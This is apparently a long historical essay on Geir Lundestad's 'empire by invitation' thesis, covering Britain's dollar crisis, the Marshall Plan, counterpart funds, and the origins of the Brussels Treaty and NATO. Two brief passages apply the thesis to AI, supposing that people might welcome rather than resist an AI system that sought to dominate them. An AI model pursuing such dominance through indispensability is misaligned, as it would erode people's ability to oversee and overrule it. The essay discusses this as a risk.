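# Empire by invitation: American power in postwar Western Europe and the prospect of a dominant AI that people welcome

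## Western Europe and the United States after 1945

In 1986 the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad introduced the phrase "empire by invitation" to describe the position of the United States in Western Europe after the Second World War. Within five years of the German surrender, the United States had become the region's main source of outside money and had promised to help defend it. Lundestad argued that Western European governments had largely asked for this. Historians have since debated whether American power there was an empire at all and how far an invitation explains it.

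### The gap in strength

The war made the United States richer and ruined most of its competitors. By Lundestad's figures, the United States produced about half of the world's output in 1945. It was also the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Germany was under occupation, and France had only just been liberated. Britain had won the war without being invaded, but it could not cover its foreign spending.

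In 1938 Britain's gold and dollar reserves roughly matched its debts to the countries that used sterling, at about £500 million each. In 1945 the reserves were a little over £600 million and the debts were about £3.5 billion. Britain had also sold more than a quarter of its prewar foreign investments, and so lost income that used to pay for imports. The Treasury expected exports to take three to five years to recover and the country to run up another £1.25 billion of deficit in the meantime.

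The United States was about to end Lend-Lease, the wartime programme that had supplied its allies without immediate payment. Two days before Japan surrendered, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1945) warned ministers in *Our Overseas Financial Prospects* that Britain was "virtually bankrupt" unless it could arrange American aid of about $5 billion on terms it could accept. Without that aid, it risked "a financial Dunkirk", a reference to the evacuation of the British army from France in 1940. Britain would have to retreat suddenly from its commitments overseas, fall to the rank of a second-class power, and endure more austerity at home than during the war. Keynes expected the Americans to insist on their own ideas about trade and currency policy, and thought they might bring up bases and islands too. He doubted that a financial Dunkirk would happen, because Britain would "in the end accept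 the best terms we can get", but he added that this might be the start of "later trouble and bitter feelings".

That last remark is relevant to Lundestad's account. Britain was the strongest state in Western Europe, yet its government went to Washington because it had no good alternative.

### Why Europe was short of dollars

The rest of Western Europe had a similar problem. It needed food, coal and machinery, which in the late 1940s came mainly from the United States, and American sellers wanted dollars. A country could get dollars by exporting, selling gold or foreign assets, borrowing, or receiving them as a gift. Europe exported too little and was running out of gold and foreign assets to sell. Economists called the shortfall the "dollar gap".

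In 1947 William Clayton, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, estimated that Europe would run a deficit of $5 billion that year just to maintain a bare minimum standard of living, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe*. Europe was buying 30 million tons of American coal at $20 a ton and 12 million tons of bread grains at over $100 a ton, which together came to more than a third of the deficit. Freight made up 22 to 23 percent of the cost of imports on average. Meanwhile, The National Archives' *Marshall Aid*, a British government paper, puts the American payments surplus at $10 billion a year in early 1947.

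In *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl traces Europe's need for American coal to Germany, which had traditionally exported coal, steel and machinery to its neighbours. German heavy industry was working far below capacity, and Allied policy at first aimed to cut it back, so these goods had to come from America. Bad weather in 1946–47 then disrupted food rationing and made the coal shortage worse.

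George Marshall, the American secretary of state, described another part of the mechanism in the address printed in full in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Speech*. Factories were making too little for farmers to buy, so farmers saw no point in selling crops for money they could not use. They turned fields over to grazing and fed their grain to animals, and the cities went short of food. Governments then spent their foreign currency on imported food, which left less for the machinery needed to get the factories going again.

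Economists disagreed about how deep the problem went. Charles Kindleberger, who helped put the Marshall Plan together, blamed Europe's lagging productivity and thought that only sustained American lending could fill the gap. Milton Friedman blamed exchange rates that governments had fixed too high, as the American Economic Association's *Views on the dollar shortage controversy* (2026) recounts. If Friedman was right, Europe was less helpless, because its governments could have narrowed the gap themselves by letting their currencies fall, though imported food would then have cost their voters more.

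### The Marshall Plan, the Brussels Treaty and NATO

In a speech at Harvard University on 5 June 1947, Marshall offered American help with European recovery. He named no sum and said the initiative had to come from Europe. Sixteen countries began meeting in Paris on 12 July, and by September they had asked for about $19 billion over four years. The American law that set up the programme took effect on 3 April 1948.

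Estimates of total Marshall Plan aid vary slightly depending on what is counted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) gives $13.3 billion up to mid-1952. Britain received the most, about $3.2 billion, followed by France with $2.7 billion, Italy with $1.5 billion and West Germany with $1.4 billion. More than 90 percent of the aid was in grants. The American agency in charge paid for the goods in dollars. The receiving country paid for them in its own currency, into a national fund that the agency then used for investment in that country. Europeans could therefore import American goods without first finding dollars.

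The offer did not formally exclude the Soviet Union. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to the first talks in Paris but walked out on 2 July, calling the plan American economic imperialism. Poland and Czechoslovakia had shown interest but then followed Moscow in rejecting it. The George C. Marshall Foundation cites an estimate that the Soviet Union took some $14 billion out of Eastern Europe between 1948 and 1953, about as much as the United States put into Western Europe.

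Marshall Plan aid hardly exceeded 2.5 percent of the recipients' national product, according to Ritschl, and earlier American schemes had paid out more per year between 1945 and 1947. Some economic historians answer that the aid mattered more than its size suggests, because it relieved shortages that were holding up whole industries, such as the lack of raw materials for West German factories. Ritschl puts more weight on the conditions attached to the aid, which were freer trade within Europe, the rebuilding of West Germany, and a halt in claims on Germany for reparations and war debts. France in particular accepted these terms under heavy American pressure, which complicates the account of the Marshall Plan as a gift that Europeans asked for.

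Military arrangements followed the financial ones. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and on 17 March Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed the Brussels Treaty, formally the *Treaty of Economic, Social and Cultural Collaboration and Collective Self-Defence* (1948). For fifty years, if any of the five was attacked in Europe, the others had to give it "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". The text names only Germany as a possible aggressor, although by then the Soviet Union worried the signatories at least as much. CVCE's *The Brussels Treaty* (1948) records that the treaty came into force on 25 August 1948 and led to the creation of an organisation called the Western Union.

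The five were too weak to hold off the Soviet army by themselves. NATO's *Founding treaty* (2022) explains that the United States would give military support only to a Europe that had united first, which gave the five another reason to organise. Talks with the Americans and Canadians began that summer, around the time the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

The result was the North Atlantic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in Washington on 4 April 1949: the five Brussels powers, the United States, Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, Norway and Portugal. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) grew up to carry out the treaty. Under Article 5 of *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member must then take "such action as it deems necessary". This wording is much weaker than that of the Brussels treaty. The Europeans had wanted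 to be certain of American help, but the United States refused any promise that would take it into a war automatically, and the treaty followed the American version. After twenty years, any member could leave on one year's notice.

### Lundestad among the historians

Lundestad, who later directed the Norwegian Nobel Institute, was teaching at the University of Tromsø when he published *Empire by Invitation? The United States and Western Europe, 1945–1952*. The article came late in a long debate over who started the Cold War. According to an essay from the British Association for American Studies, American writing on the subject is usually divided into orthodoxy, revisionism and post-revisionism, which appeared roughly in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s.

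Orthodox historians, whom Lundestad and others call traditionalists, argue that the Soviet Union pushed outward from 1944 on and that the United States reacted, somewhat slowly, to defend free countries. Herbert Feis's *Churchill, Roosevelt, Stalin* (1957) is a standard example.

Revisionists, many of them writing in anger at the Vietnam War, denied that the United States had been an innocent bystander. William Appleman Williams traced its policy to a long search for open markets overseas. Joyce and Gabriel Kolko, in *The Limits of Power* (1972), treated that policy as a pursuit of narrow American interests. Several revisionists also stressed the memory of the Depression, which had persuaded American leaders that prosperity at home depended on selling abroad. A critic in The New York Review of Books challenged the economic explanation by pointing out that some of the keenest promoters of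 trade in the 1940s wanted an understanding with Moscow, because they thought it the surest way to find customers.

By the 1980s John Lewis Gaddis had popularized a middle position. *The New Cold War Debate*, in The National Interest, summarizes it as the view that American leaders were neither wicked nor desperate to unload surplus goods, and that Europeans feared the Soviet Union at least as much as Americans did.

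Lundestad belongs with the post-revisionists, but he conceded more to the revisionists than most of them did. He agreed that American expansion was the main development of the period, and he was willing to call it an empire. He thought the traditionalists, focused on Eastern Europe, had missed how much further American influence spread than Soviet influence. But he disagreed with the revisionists about the cause of this expansion, which they had looked for in Washington and in American business and ideology. He found that the governments in London, Paris, Brussels and Oslo had pressed the United States for more money and a firmer military commitment, often before Washington was ready to give either. He concluded that if the United States had an empire in Western Europe, it was "to a large extent" an empire by invitation.

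He hedged this claim in ways that later users of the phrase tend to drop. The first half of the title ends with a question mark. The title also gives the dates 1945 and 1952, so the article makes no claim about how Europeans felt from the 1960s onwards. "To a large extent" allows for exceptions such as the pressure France faced over Germany, and West Germany itself, where American troops had arrived as conquerors. The invitations also do not explain why the United States accepted them. American officials had their own reasons, chiefly fear of communism and of losing Europe as a trading partner. They might have refused the same requests in another decade, as they had stayed out of European alliances after the First World War.

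Even with these limits, the case is puzzling. Many theorists of international politics expect states to arm or ally against one that grows much stronger than the rest. No state had ever been as far ahead as the United States was in 1945, yet the countries of Western Europe formed an alliance with it and worried mostly that it would withdraw from Europe.

The same question applies to artificial intelligence. People might not resist an AI system that tried to dominate them if they wanted its services, and they might well ask it to do more. That would weaken a common reason for optimism, which is that people would resist such a system.

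## Whether American power in Western Europe was an empire

Lundestad used the word "empire" loosely, for a hierarchy in which one power is much stronger than the others. The United States was indisputably much stronger than Western Europe in 1945, but a state can be rich, well armed and popular abroad without deciding anything for other countries. If the United States decided little for Western Europeans, their lack of resistance needs no special explanation.

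### Definitions

In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle defined empire as one state's control over the "effective political sovereignty" of another society, meaning control over both its internal and external policy. This control can be formal, where the stronger state governs through its own officials, or informal, where the weaker state stays legally independent but its government follows the stronger state's wishes.

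Hegemony is narrower than empire, and Doyle uses ancient Athens and Sparta to distinguish the two. Athens took tribute from its allies and interfered in their courts and constitutions, while Sparta mainly required its allies to follow it in war. A state that only leads an alliance has less power still, because its allies can refuse it even if it pays most of the costs and does most of the persuading.

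| Relationship | What the stronger state decides | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Formal empire | Domestic and foreign policy, through its own officials | A foreign official can lawfully cancel a local law |
| Informal empire | Domestic and foreign policy, through a legally independent government | The government drops domestic policies it wants because it fears punishment |
| Hegemony | The main lines of foreign and defence policy | The government can defy the stronger state safely at home, but seldom abroad |
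| Alliance leadership | Nothing by itself | The government can refuse on foreign policy too, and keep its protection |

Informal empire is hard to detect because obedience looks much like agreement. The political scientist Daniel Nexon argues on the blog Duck of Minerva that often the only way to tell them apart is to wait until a weaker state breaks an unwritten rule and see whether it suffers a heavy, one-sided punishment. He gives American intervention in the Caribbean as an example. Czechoslovakia's refusal of Marshall Plan aid is another. Its government first accepted the invitation to the Paris talks and withdrew only after Stalin had summoned its ministers to Moscow.

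The structure of the relationship also helps show whether it was an empire. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, argue that empires rule through local intermediaries and strike a distinct bargain with each subject territory. The territories have few ties to one another, so the structure resembles a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim. The centre can then play the territories off against each other, and divide and rule replaces the balance of power.

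By this standard, American conduct in Europe was odd for an empire. Washington told sixteen countries to draw up a recovery programme together and kept pressing them to unite, so it helped to build the rim. Its military dealings were closer to the imperial pattern. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, points out that an American law of 1949 required countries receiving military aid to grant facilities and operating rights, and each country did so in a separate agreement with Washington. The United States also threatened to rearm Germany on its own to get more from Germany's neighbours.

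David Lake, also a political scientist, prefers to speak of degrees of hierarchy. One state has authority over another when it can give orders that the other accepts a duty to obey, and the hierarchy grows with the number of issues those orders cover. If a country already lets a stronger state forbid it certain allies, the hierarchy deepens when it also accepts orders to join a war. Empire lies towards the far end of this scale, so in Lake's view there is no sharp point at which an alliance becomes an empire.

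Lake measures hierarchy in security matters partly by the number of American troops in a country relative to its population, and partly by how many allies the country has that the United States lacks. To get the alliance score, Lake adds one to the number of those outside allies and divides 1 by the total, so a country with none scores 1 and a country with three scores a quarter. A country with no American alliance scores zero. In 1995 nearly all of Western Europe had the top score. The score is doubtful evidence of authority. Lake reads a long failure to find other allies as a sign that a country accepts American influence, but a country facing the Soviet army may have had nobody else to ask.

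### Germany and Greece

American control was strongest in the American zone of occupied Germany, where General Lucius Clay ran the military government. In December 1946 the state of Hesse voted on a new constitution. Clay insisted on a separate vote on Article 41, which would put mining, steel, power and the railways into public ownership. About 72 percent voted for it, but the military government stopped the state from carrying it out. In 1948 Clay also suspended the parts of the works council laws in Hesse and Württemberg-Baden that would have given employees a say in business decisions, which Germans call codetermination.

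Clay's stated reason was that such large questions should wait for a national German government. This had some merit, and a West German parliament did exist by late 1949. But the delay favoured opponents of socialisation. Parties that preferred private ownership won the first federal election, and large-scale socialisation never followed. Codetermination, however, returned once the Allies had relaxed their control. In 1951 the West German parliament gave workers half the seats on supervisory boards in coal and steel, over the protests of American business groups.

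The American occupation of Germany was formal rule by any of the definitions above, even if the Americans meant it to be temporary. Nexon agrees that the United States had an imperial relationship with Germany while it occupied the country. However, the United States gained this control by conquest, and no German government had invited it.

The Greek government did ask for American help. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support the Greek government, which was fighting a communist-led insurgency. On 3 March Greece sent a formal request, which American officials had drafted, for American money, administrators and experts. The aid mission that followed had a say in the Greek budget, and an American headed the agency that controlled the country's foreign trade.

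The Greek government almost certainly wanted help, since it was short of money and in danger of losing a civil war. The American drafting of its request mainly affected the terms, because it made close supervision part of what Greece had "asked" for. Greece kept its king, parliament and legal independence, but for several years its relationship with the United States came close to Doyle's definition of informal empire. Even so, Greek ministers stalled on taxing the wealthy, knowing that the Americans could hardly cut off aid without handing victory to the insurgents.

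### How counterpart funds worked

Elsewhere in Western Europe the Americans had no such officials, and relied more on the conditions attached to aid. Each country in the Marshall Plan had to sign an agreement with the United States, promising to stabilise its currency, balance its budget as soon as practicable, and work with the other members to lower trade barriers. These promises were vague, but the "counterpart fund" gave Washington something more specific to bargain with. Each government paid local currency into this account in return for American grants.

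Suppose that a French mill needs $1 million worth of American cotton, and that a dollar costs 300 francs. (The figures are invented to keep the sums simple.)

1. The French government includes the cotton in its request for aid. The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the American agency in charge of the plan, approves it as a grant.
2. The ECA pays the American exporter $1 million.
3. The mill pays 300 million francs for the cotton, and the French government deposits this sum in a special account.
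4. The United States takes 5 percent, or 15 million francs, for its own expenses and for buying raw materials.
5. The remaining 285 million francs belong to France, but the government can spend them only in ways that the ECA agrees to, such as building a power station.

The cotton was the only thing France got from abroad. The francs were already in the country, and in principle the government could have raised the same amount through taxes. It is therefore less obvious why France's need for American consent to spend them gave Washington leverage.

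As long as the ECA withholds its consent, the mill's money is out of circulation. To build the power station anyway, the government must find another 285 million francs. It can raise taxes, which may bring down the cabinet, borrow from savers who distrust the currency, or print the money and push up prices. American consent therefore mattered most to governments with the weakest finances. France relied on the fund for much of the investment in the Monnet Plan, its programme for modernising industry. Britain could borrow at home and used nearly all of its counterpart money to pay down public debt, so an American refusal would have done it little harm.

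Using this power could also defeat its purpose. In 1948 the ECA held back money to press French governments for higher taxes and tighter credit. But if the pressure stopped investment or brought down a centrist cabinet, the French Communists stood to gain, and keeping them out of power was one of the main American aims. The ECA tended to settle for promises and partial reforms. Chiarella Esposito's history of the funds in France and Italy is titled *America's Feeble Weapon* (1994). "Feeble" seems about right if the test is whether the Americans could make a government reverse its policy, though delays in releasing the money were a real nuisance to French ministers.

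### France, Britain and Sweden

France made some concessions at home in return for American credit. In a 1946 agreement, it replaced its prewar limits on American films with a rule reserving four weeks in every thirteen for French ones. After protests from the French film industry, the two governments raised this to five weeks in 1948. Meanwhile, France nationalised its coal mines, its gas and electricity industries and its largest banks, and the United States kept lending to it. American pressure had much more effect on French policy towards Germany, and France gave up its hopes of keeping Germany weak.

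Hessians voted in December 1946 to take their mines into public ownership, but the American officials who governed Hesse blocked the plan. Britain nationalised its coal mines the following month, while living partly on an American loan. American officials had little liking for that policy either, but in Britain they could only complain.

That $3.75 billion loan required Britain, from July 1947, to let foreigners change the pounds they earned from current trade into dollars. So many did that Britain ran short of dollars and suspended the arrangement after five weeks. This openly breached an important American condition, so it is a good test of Nexon's kind. Washington briefly froze the last $400 million of the loan and then released it. Britain went on to receive more Marshall Plan aid than any other country.

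The United States could punish its allies much more harshly over their policy abroad. After Dutch forces attacked the Indonesian republic in December 1948, it suspended Marshall Plan aid for the Dutch-run territory there, and members of Congress threatened the aid to the Netherlands itself. The Dutch gave up sovereignty over most of Indonesia a year later. In 1956 Washington refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt. The allies were also less free in defence than in domestic policy. Lake notes that NATO's supreme commander in Europe has always been an American general who reports to the president.

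This is closer to hegemony than to informal empire. In *US–Europe 1950–89*, Dobson and Marsh similarly argue that after 1950 American officials could not topple inconvenient leaders in Western Europe, turn its states into clients, or rely on aid to get the outcomes they wanted. But American officials also intervened covertly in elections, most famously in Italy, so these states' freedom in domestic politics had limits.

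Neutral Sweden took a little over $100 million in Marshall Plan aid but had no alliance with the United States and no American bases, so it scores zero on Lake's security measure. It still came under American pressure, and by 1951 it was quietly following much of the Western embargo on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc, partly because it needed American goods that Washington could withhold. The Swedish Social Democrats' domestic policies were much like those of the Labour government in Norway, which had joined NATO. If membership had brought American control over domestic policy, one would expect the two countries' policies to differ more.

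### Control through like-minded governments

A serious objection to judging control by open quarrels is that few would arise if the United States helped its friends stay in power. Lake's *Indirect Rule* develops this idea, describing an arrangement in which a group inside the weaker state adopts policies that the stronger state prefers, and the stronger state supports that group in return.

Lake (2020), in *How to Run an Empire*, puts this into a simple model. Policy is a point on a line from 0, which the opposition wants, to 1, which the United States wants. The friendly group wants something in between. Without American help, policy ends up at

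x = λπ

where π is the group's effort to influence policy and λ is the competence of its leader. With American support worth γ, policy ends up at

x = λ(π + γ)

For example, a leader with a competence of 0.8 and a group whose effort is 0.5 move policy to 0.4 on their own. If the United States adds support of 0.25, policy moves to 0.6. The American contribution is 0.2, which is the leader's competence multiplied by American support (λγ). No foreign official has given an order, and the government may well have won a fair election.

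Lake thinks this describes Western Europe after 1945, and his main example is the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer. Indirect rule is compatible with democracy and "appears 'voluntary'" when the friendly group is large, but a small group, as in much of Central America, has to rule as an autocracy.

Lake's model explains how real American influence could go unnoticed, but not how much influence there was. Lake rates the pro-American groups in Europe as powerful, well led, and close to the United States in what they wanted. In his model, each of these traits also makes it more likely that such groups would govern without American help. Adenauer was a conservative anti-communist long before American aid arrived. Showing that he governed under indirect rule would require an estimate of what he would have done without American support, which ratings of "high" or "moderate" do not provide.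 In a review for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Benjamin Fordham finds the mechanism persuasive but thinks it is not the only process at work in Lake's cases (Fordham).

### The dispute over the word

Some scholars think "empire" is an accurate word. Renfro and Alessio, a political scientist and a historian, complain in *Empire?* that political scientists tie the word too closely to conquest. The Ottoman sultan left many outlying provinces to local rulers as long as they paid tribute and caused no trouble, and the threat of force was usually enough to make them comply. A definition that requires permanent occupation would exclude these provinces from the Ottoman Empire. Renfro and Alessio call an unequal relationship an informal empire if the stronger state arranged it and can often make the weaker one do things it otherwise would not.

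They are right about the Ottomans, but their definition is too broad. It could cover Sweden's compliance with the embargo, and a word that applies to both Sweden and occupied Hesse does little to distinguish them. Tyrone Groh and James Lockhart argue more generally in War on the Rocks that stretching "empire" makes it meaningless and confuses it with hegemony. *Empire of Confusion*, a reply in the same outlet, argues that the structure of the relationships can restore some clarity.

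Deudney and Ikenberry, in *America's Impact*, define empire narrowly, as direct coercive rule by one people over another. They admit that the United States has sometimes behaved imperially, but argue that on the whole it did more than any other state to end empires. This claim concerns the country's effect on the world over two and a half centuries, and could be true even though American officials supervised the Greek budget. Their definition excludes informal empire, so it cannot help decide whether the United States had one in Greece.

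Other critics accept the word "empire" but object to "by invitation". The phrase describes how the relationship began, but it can suggest that the invitation also settled what happened afterwards. Greece, for example, asked for aid, which came with American supervisors. Revisionists such as the Kolkos would add that Washington had its own aims in Europe whether or not anyone invited it. Lake's model gives another reason to object, because in it the group in power issues the invitation and its opponents have to live with the result.

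Charles Maier, an American historian of modern Europe, chose the more careful phrase "analog of empire". Dobson and Marsh group his account with Lundestad's as stressing European willingness, and Deudney and Ikenberry report that in later work Maier still hesitated to call the United States an empire. His caution suits the mixed record, because American power worked in some ways like an empire, with foreign bases and a centre that set many of the rules, but in most countries it did not control domestic policy. Nexon also thinks that Europe is "a terrible place to look" for an American empire, but he was writing about the 2000s, and he and Wright judge that the United States had been more of an imperial power during the Cold War.

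The choice of the word "empire" matters because Lundestad's case is interesting only if the Europeans welcomed a power that could really dominate them. American control was greatest in occupied Germany, where no government had invited it, and much weaker in Britain, which did much of the inviting. Greece both invited the Americans and came under extensive American control, but it was one small country in the middle of a civil war. Western Europe is therefore good evidence that states will welcome a hegemon, but rather thin evidence that they will welcome an empire. Similarly, if people rely heavily on an AI system but can still overrule it, their failure to resist it is weak evidence about how they would treat one they could not overrule.

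## How European governments asked for American money and troops

Lundestad's phrase depends on the claim that Western European governments asked the United States to come in. American and British diplomats recorded much of what they said to each other in these years, so historians can check who asked for what, when, and what answer they got.

### What counts as an invitation

An invitation is a request by one government for another to take on a role that the second has not yet offered to take. The first government must want the role filled and must have come up with the idea itself.

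Some other dealings between governments look much like invitations on paper. If the stronger state makes an offer and the weaker one accepts, both are willing, but the idea came from the stronger state. A stronger state can also prompt a request, as American officials did in March 1947 when they drafted Greece's appeal for help. States that already work together also bargain over terms, which is poor evidence of who wanted the relationship. Marshall bargained in this way in a telegram of March 1948, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1948). He was ready to consider proposals to reassure France about its security, but only if France accepted the main American plans for western Germany.

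The requests that Washington refused or stalled on are the most useful evidence that Europeans invited American power, because Washington probably had not arranged them itself. By this test, the military requests of early 1948 are better examples of invitation than the Marshall Plan.

### Loans and aid before the Marshall Plan

Britain was among the first to ask. Keynes went to Washington in September 1945 hoping for a gift of $5 billion, or at worst an interest-free loan. After three months of talks he had a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 percent, and another $650 million to settle what Britain owed for Lend-Lease. Congress took until July 1946 to approve the loan. In the spring of 1946 France sent Léon Blum, a former prime minister, and Jean Monnet, who ran its planning office. They got $650 million in new credit, less than they had wanted, and easy terms on France's wartime debts.

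Lundestad counted $4.4 billion in American help for Britain in the two years to mid-1947, $1.9 billion for France, $430 million for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and $330 million for Italy. The total was about $7 billion, or $3.5 billion a year, slightly more than the Marshall Plan later paid out annually.

These loans fit the definition of an invitation well, since the Europeans asked first and got less than they requested. But they asked for money, not protection, and Keynes wanted the money partly so that Britain could remain a great power in its own right.

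### The Marshall Plan

In his speech of 5 June 1947, Marshall made a vague offer. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, chose to treat it as a promise, and within two weeks he was in Paris to discuss a reply with his French counterpart, Georges Bidault. The American journalist I. F. Stone compared Marshall to a young man who airs some general views on marriage and finds that a quick-witted girl has said yes. Foot quotes this comparison in *The American Origins of NATO* (1984), a doctoral thesis that draws on American files opened in the 1970s. He broadly agrees with Stone, and argues that the British and French turned a suggestion into a moral commitment that Washington could not easily drop.

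Bevin and Bidault invited Molotov to join them at the end of June, and the three soon disagreed about procedure. Molotov wanted each country to send Washington its own list of needs, and he wanted to know first how much money was available. Bevin and Bidault wanted a joint programme, because Marshall had asked for one. A joint programme would have required each government to show the others the state of its economy, which Moscow was never likely to accept. The American ambassador in Paris reported that both men privately hoped Molotov would refuse. According to the newspaper report *Time Now Ripe for Consolidation of Western Europe*, Bevin later told the House of Commons that Molotov had warned Britain and France to "look out for squalls" if they went ahead. They did, and invited the rest of Europe within days.

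Bevin and Bidault did more than accept Marshall's offer. Congress would very probably have rejected a programme that sent money to the Soviet Union, so by going ahead without Molotov they gave Marshall a programme Congress could pass.

The European governments had less control over the amount, and they clearly wanted more money than the Americans wanted to give. The sixteen countries first estimated their needs at about $28 billion. Clayton warned them that Congress would never pay this, and by late September they had cut the total to about $19 billion. President Harry Truman asked Congress for $17 billion in December. Congress then voted the money a year at a time, and by Lundestad's count it came to about $14 billion, half the Europeans' first estimate.

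The Americans also had a motive that did not depend on European requests. *The Marshall Plan and the creation of the West* (2010) traces the plan mainly to the failure of American policy in occupied Germany. At Potsdam in 1945 the victors had agreed to run Germany as a single economy and also to divide it into zones, and the two decisions conflicted. Washington wanted to revive German industry, which Germany's neighbours would tolerate more easily as part of a programme that helped them too. Something like the Marshall Plan might therefore have happened even if Bevin had been slower to reply. The idea was American, and Marshall had told the Europeans to frame their answer as a request.

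### Bevin's military requests

Bevin raised the idea of an alliance with Western Europe before anyone in Washington had offered one. On 15 December 1947, as four-power talks on Germany were breaking down, he had Marshall to dinner at his London flat. He told Marshall that the West would survive only if Western Europe formed some kind of union, backed by the United States and the Dominions (Canada and the other self-governing Commonwealth countries). Marshall seemed sympathetic, but afterwards he had the British reminded that he had not approved any particular course of action.

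Bevin (1948), in *The First Aim of British Foreign Policy*, a Cabinet paper dated 4 January, was franker about his purpose. He wanted Britain to provide the political and moral leadership of a bloc that would get most of its material aid from the United States. He thought the bloc could also draw on colonial resources and become as powerful as the United States or the Soviet Union, and that Britain could show it was "not subservient" to either.

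Folly (2012), in *Protecting the Northern flank, or keeping the Cold War out of Scandinavia*, describes a more practical reason for Britain to want American troops. The British chiefs of staff had concluded in 1947 that Britain could defend itself as long as it did not first lose its forces defending Western Europe. They wanted "no more Dunkirks". But Western European countries were looking to Britain for reassurance, and keeping British forces at home would give them little. If the Americans agreed to send reinforcements, Britain would not have to send its own.

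On 27 January 1948, Lord Inverchapel, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote to Robert Lovett, Marshall's deputy, to ask for secret talks. In the letter, *The British Ambassador (Inverchapel) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, he suggested that the United States join Britain in "a general commitment to go to war with an aggressor". He conceded that Britain could not yet give firm assurances about its own part in any fighting on the Continent.

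American officials disagreed about how to answer. John Hickerson, who ran European affairs at the State Department, thought that a European defence pact would have no practical value unless the United States joined. George Kennan, the head of the department's planning staff, welcomed a European union but wanted it to start with politics and economics, and did not think the United States should sign a treaty. When Inverchapel called on Hickerson on 21 January to find out which way American officials were leaning, Hickerson read him Kennan's views and then gave his own.

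Lovett put Bevin off on 2 February. Bevin complained that this created a vicious circle, because his Western Union would probably fail without an American promise, and the Americans would not discuss a promise until the Union had succeeded. When Inverchapel came back on 7 February, Lovett told him, "You are in effect asking us to pour concrete before we see the blueprints." Hickerson's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1948), the note of this meeting, also gives Lovett's reasons. Congress was still debating the Marshall Plan, and news of a military commitment might lose votes for it. Marshall also thought it very important that the initiative stay in Europe. Gladwyn Jebb, a senior British diplomat, travelled to Washington that month to sound out the Americans, but London ordered him home before he had spoken to the State Department.

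These refusals are strong evidence that Washington had not prompted Bevin to ask. But the Americans also tried to shape the treaty. Bevin and Bidault had proposed treaties modelled on the Treaty of Dunkirk, their 1947 pact against Germany. The State Department preferred the Rio Treaty, in which the countries of the Americas had promised to help one another against any attacker. Marshall sent a copy to the Belgian prime minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, who had also asked for reassurance. The State Department's *United States encouragement of a Western European Union*, a list of the main exchanges, dates Marshall's telegram to Belgium to 10 January, three days before Bevin's first formal message. Spaak drafted a treaty along Rio lines and later thanked the Americans for helping to persuade Britain and France. Folly is less sure that the American advice was decisive, because by March a treaty against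 Germany alone seemed irrelevant.

Bevin's public language suited American tastes too. On 22 January he told Parliament that it was time for Western Europe to unite. Time magazine wrote that this was just what American supporters of the Marshall Plan had been waiting for. John Foster Dulles, a prominent Republican, had suggested something similar to a Senate committee two days earlier.

### Washington's answer in March 1948

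The communist takeover in Prague on 25 February set off another round of requests. The next day Bevin asked the American ambassador for private talks, preferably in Washington, on how to stop dictatorship from spreading. France indicated that it would sign a secret alliance with Britain and the Benelux countries if the United States was associated with it in some form. Marshall still held back. He had told the American cabinet that people greatly exaggerated the danger of war, and on 27 February he replied to the French that the Europeans should first make clear what they would do themselves. Bidault tried again on 2 March, and two days later sent a message intended for Truman.

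Norway gave Bevin a better argument. On 8 March its foreign minister, Halvard Lange, told the British ambassador that the Soviet Union might soon demand a pact, and asked Britain and the United States what help Norway could expect if attacked. The American ambassador said he was in no position to discuss it. In a note to Washington on 11 March, the British Embassy (1948) passed on Bevin's warning that if Norway gave way, Russia would appear on the Atlantic and the whole Scandinavian system would collapse. Bevin proposed a regional pact including the United States and Canada. Marshall replied the next day that the Americans were "prepared to proceed at once" with talks on an Atlantic security system.

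Bevin was playing up a rumour. The Norwegians had heard from three sources that the Soviets might make a demand, but no demand had arrived, and they intended to reject it if it did. Britain was also unsure whether it wanted Norway as an ally, and Folly finds that it was still ambivalent in early 1949.

### From the Pentagon talks to the treaty

American, British and Canadian officials began meeting secretly in the Pentagon on 22 March. According to the Canadian outlet The Hub, the British and Canadians knew they were asking for something the United States had never done in peacetime. The three countries left out the French, largely for fear of leaks to Moscow, although one of the British diplomats, Donald Maclean, was a Soviet agent. By 1 April the officials had agreed on a paper recommending a treaty.

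Washington then slowed again. It was an election year, the Republicans controlled the Senate, and a treaty needed a two-thirds majority there. In April, Bevin and Bidault (1948) wrote in *Joint Message From the British Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs (Bevin)* that it seemed "imperative that the United States should now take an initiative", although the Americans had been saying since the previous June that the initiative had to come from Europe.

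In June the Senate passed a resolution sponsored by Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of its foreign relations committee. It favoured American association with regional defence pacts, provided that the members helped themselves and one another. Wider talks, now including the French, Belgians and Dutch, opened in Washington on 6 July. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the First Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948), Lovett began by recalling Bevin's approach and then said that the United States "did not contemplate any kind of a guarantee". He also repeated a phrase from the Senate, that America could not afford "to re-build a fire trap", meaning that the Europeans would have to unite more closely. The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948) show that three days later the Dutch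 ambassador was still asking whether the Americans had some form of participation in mind.

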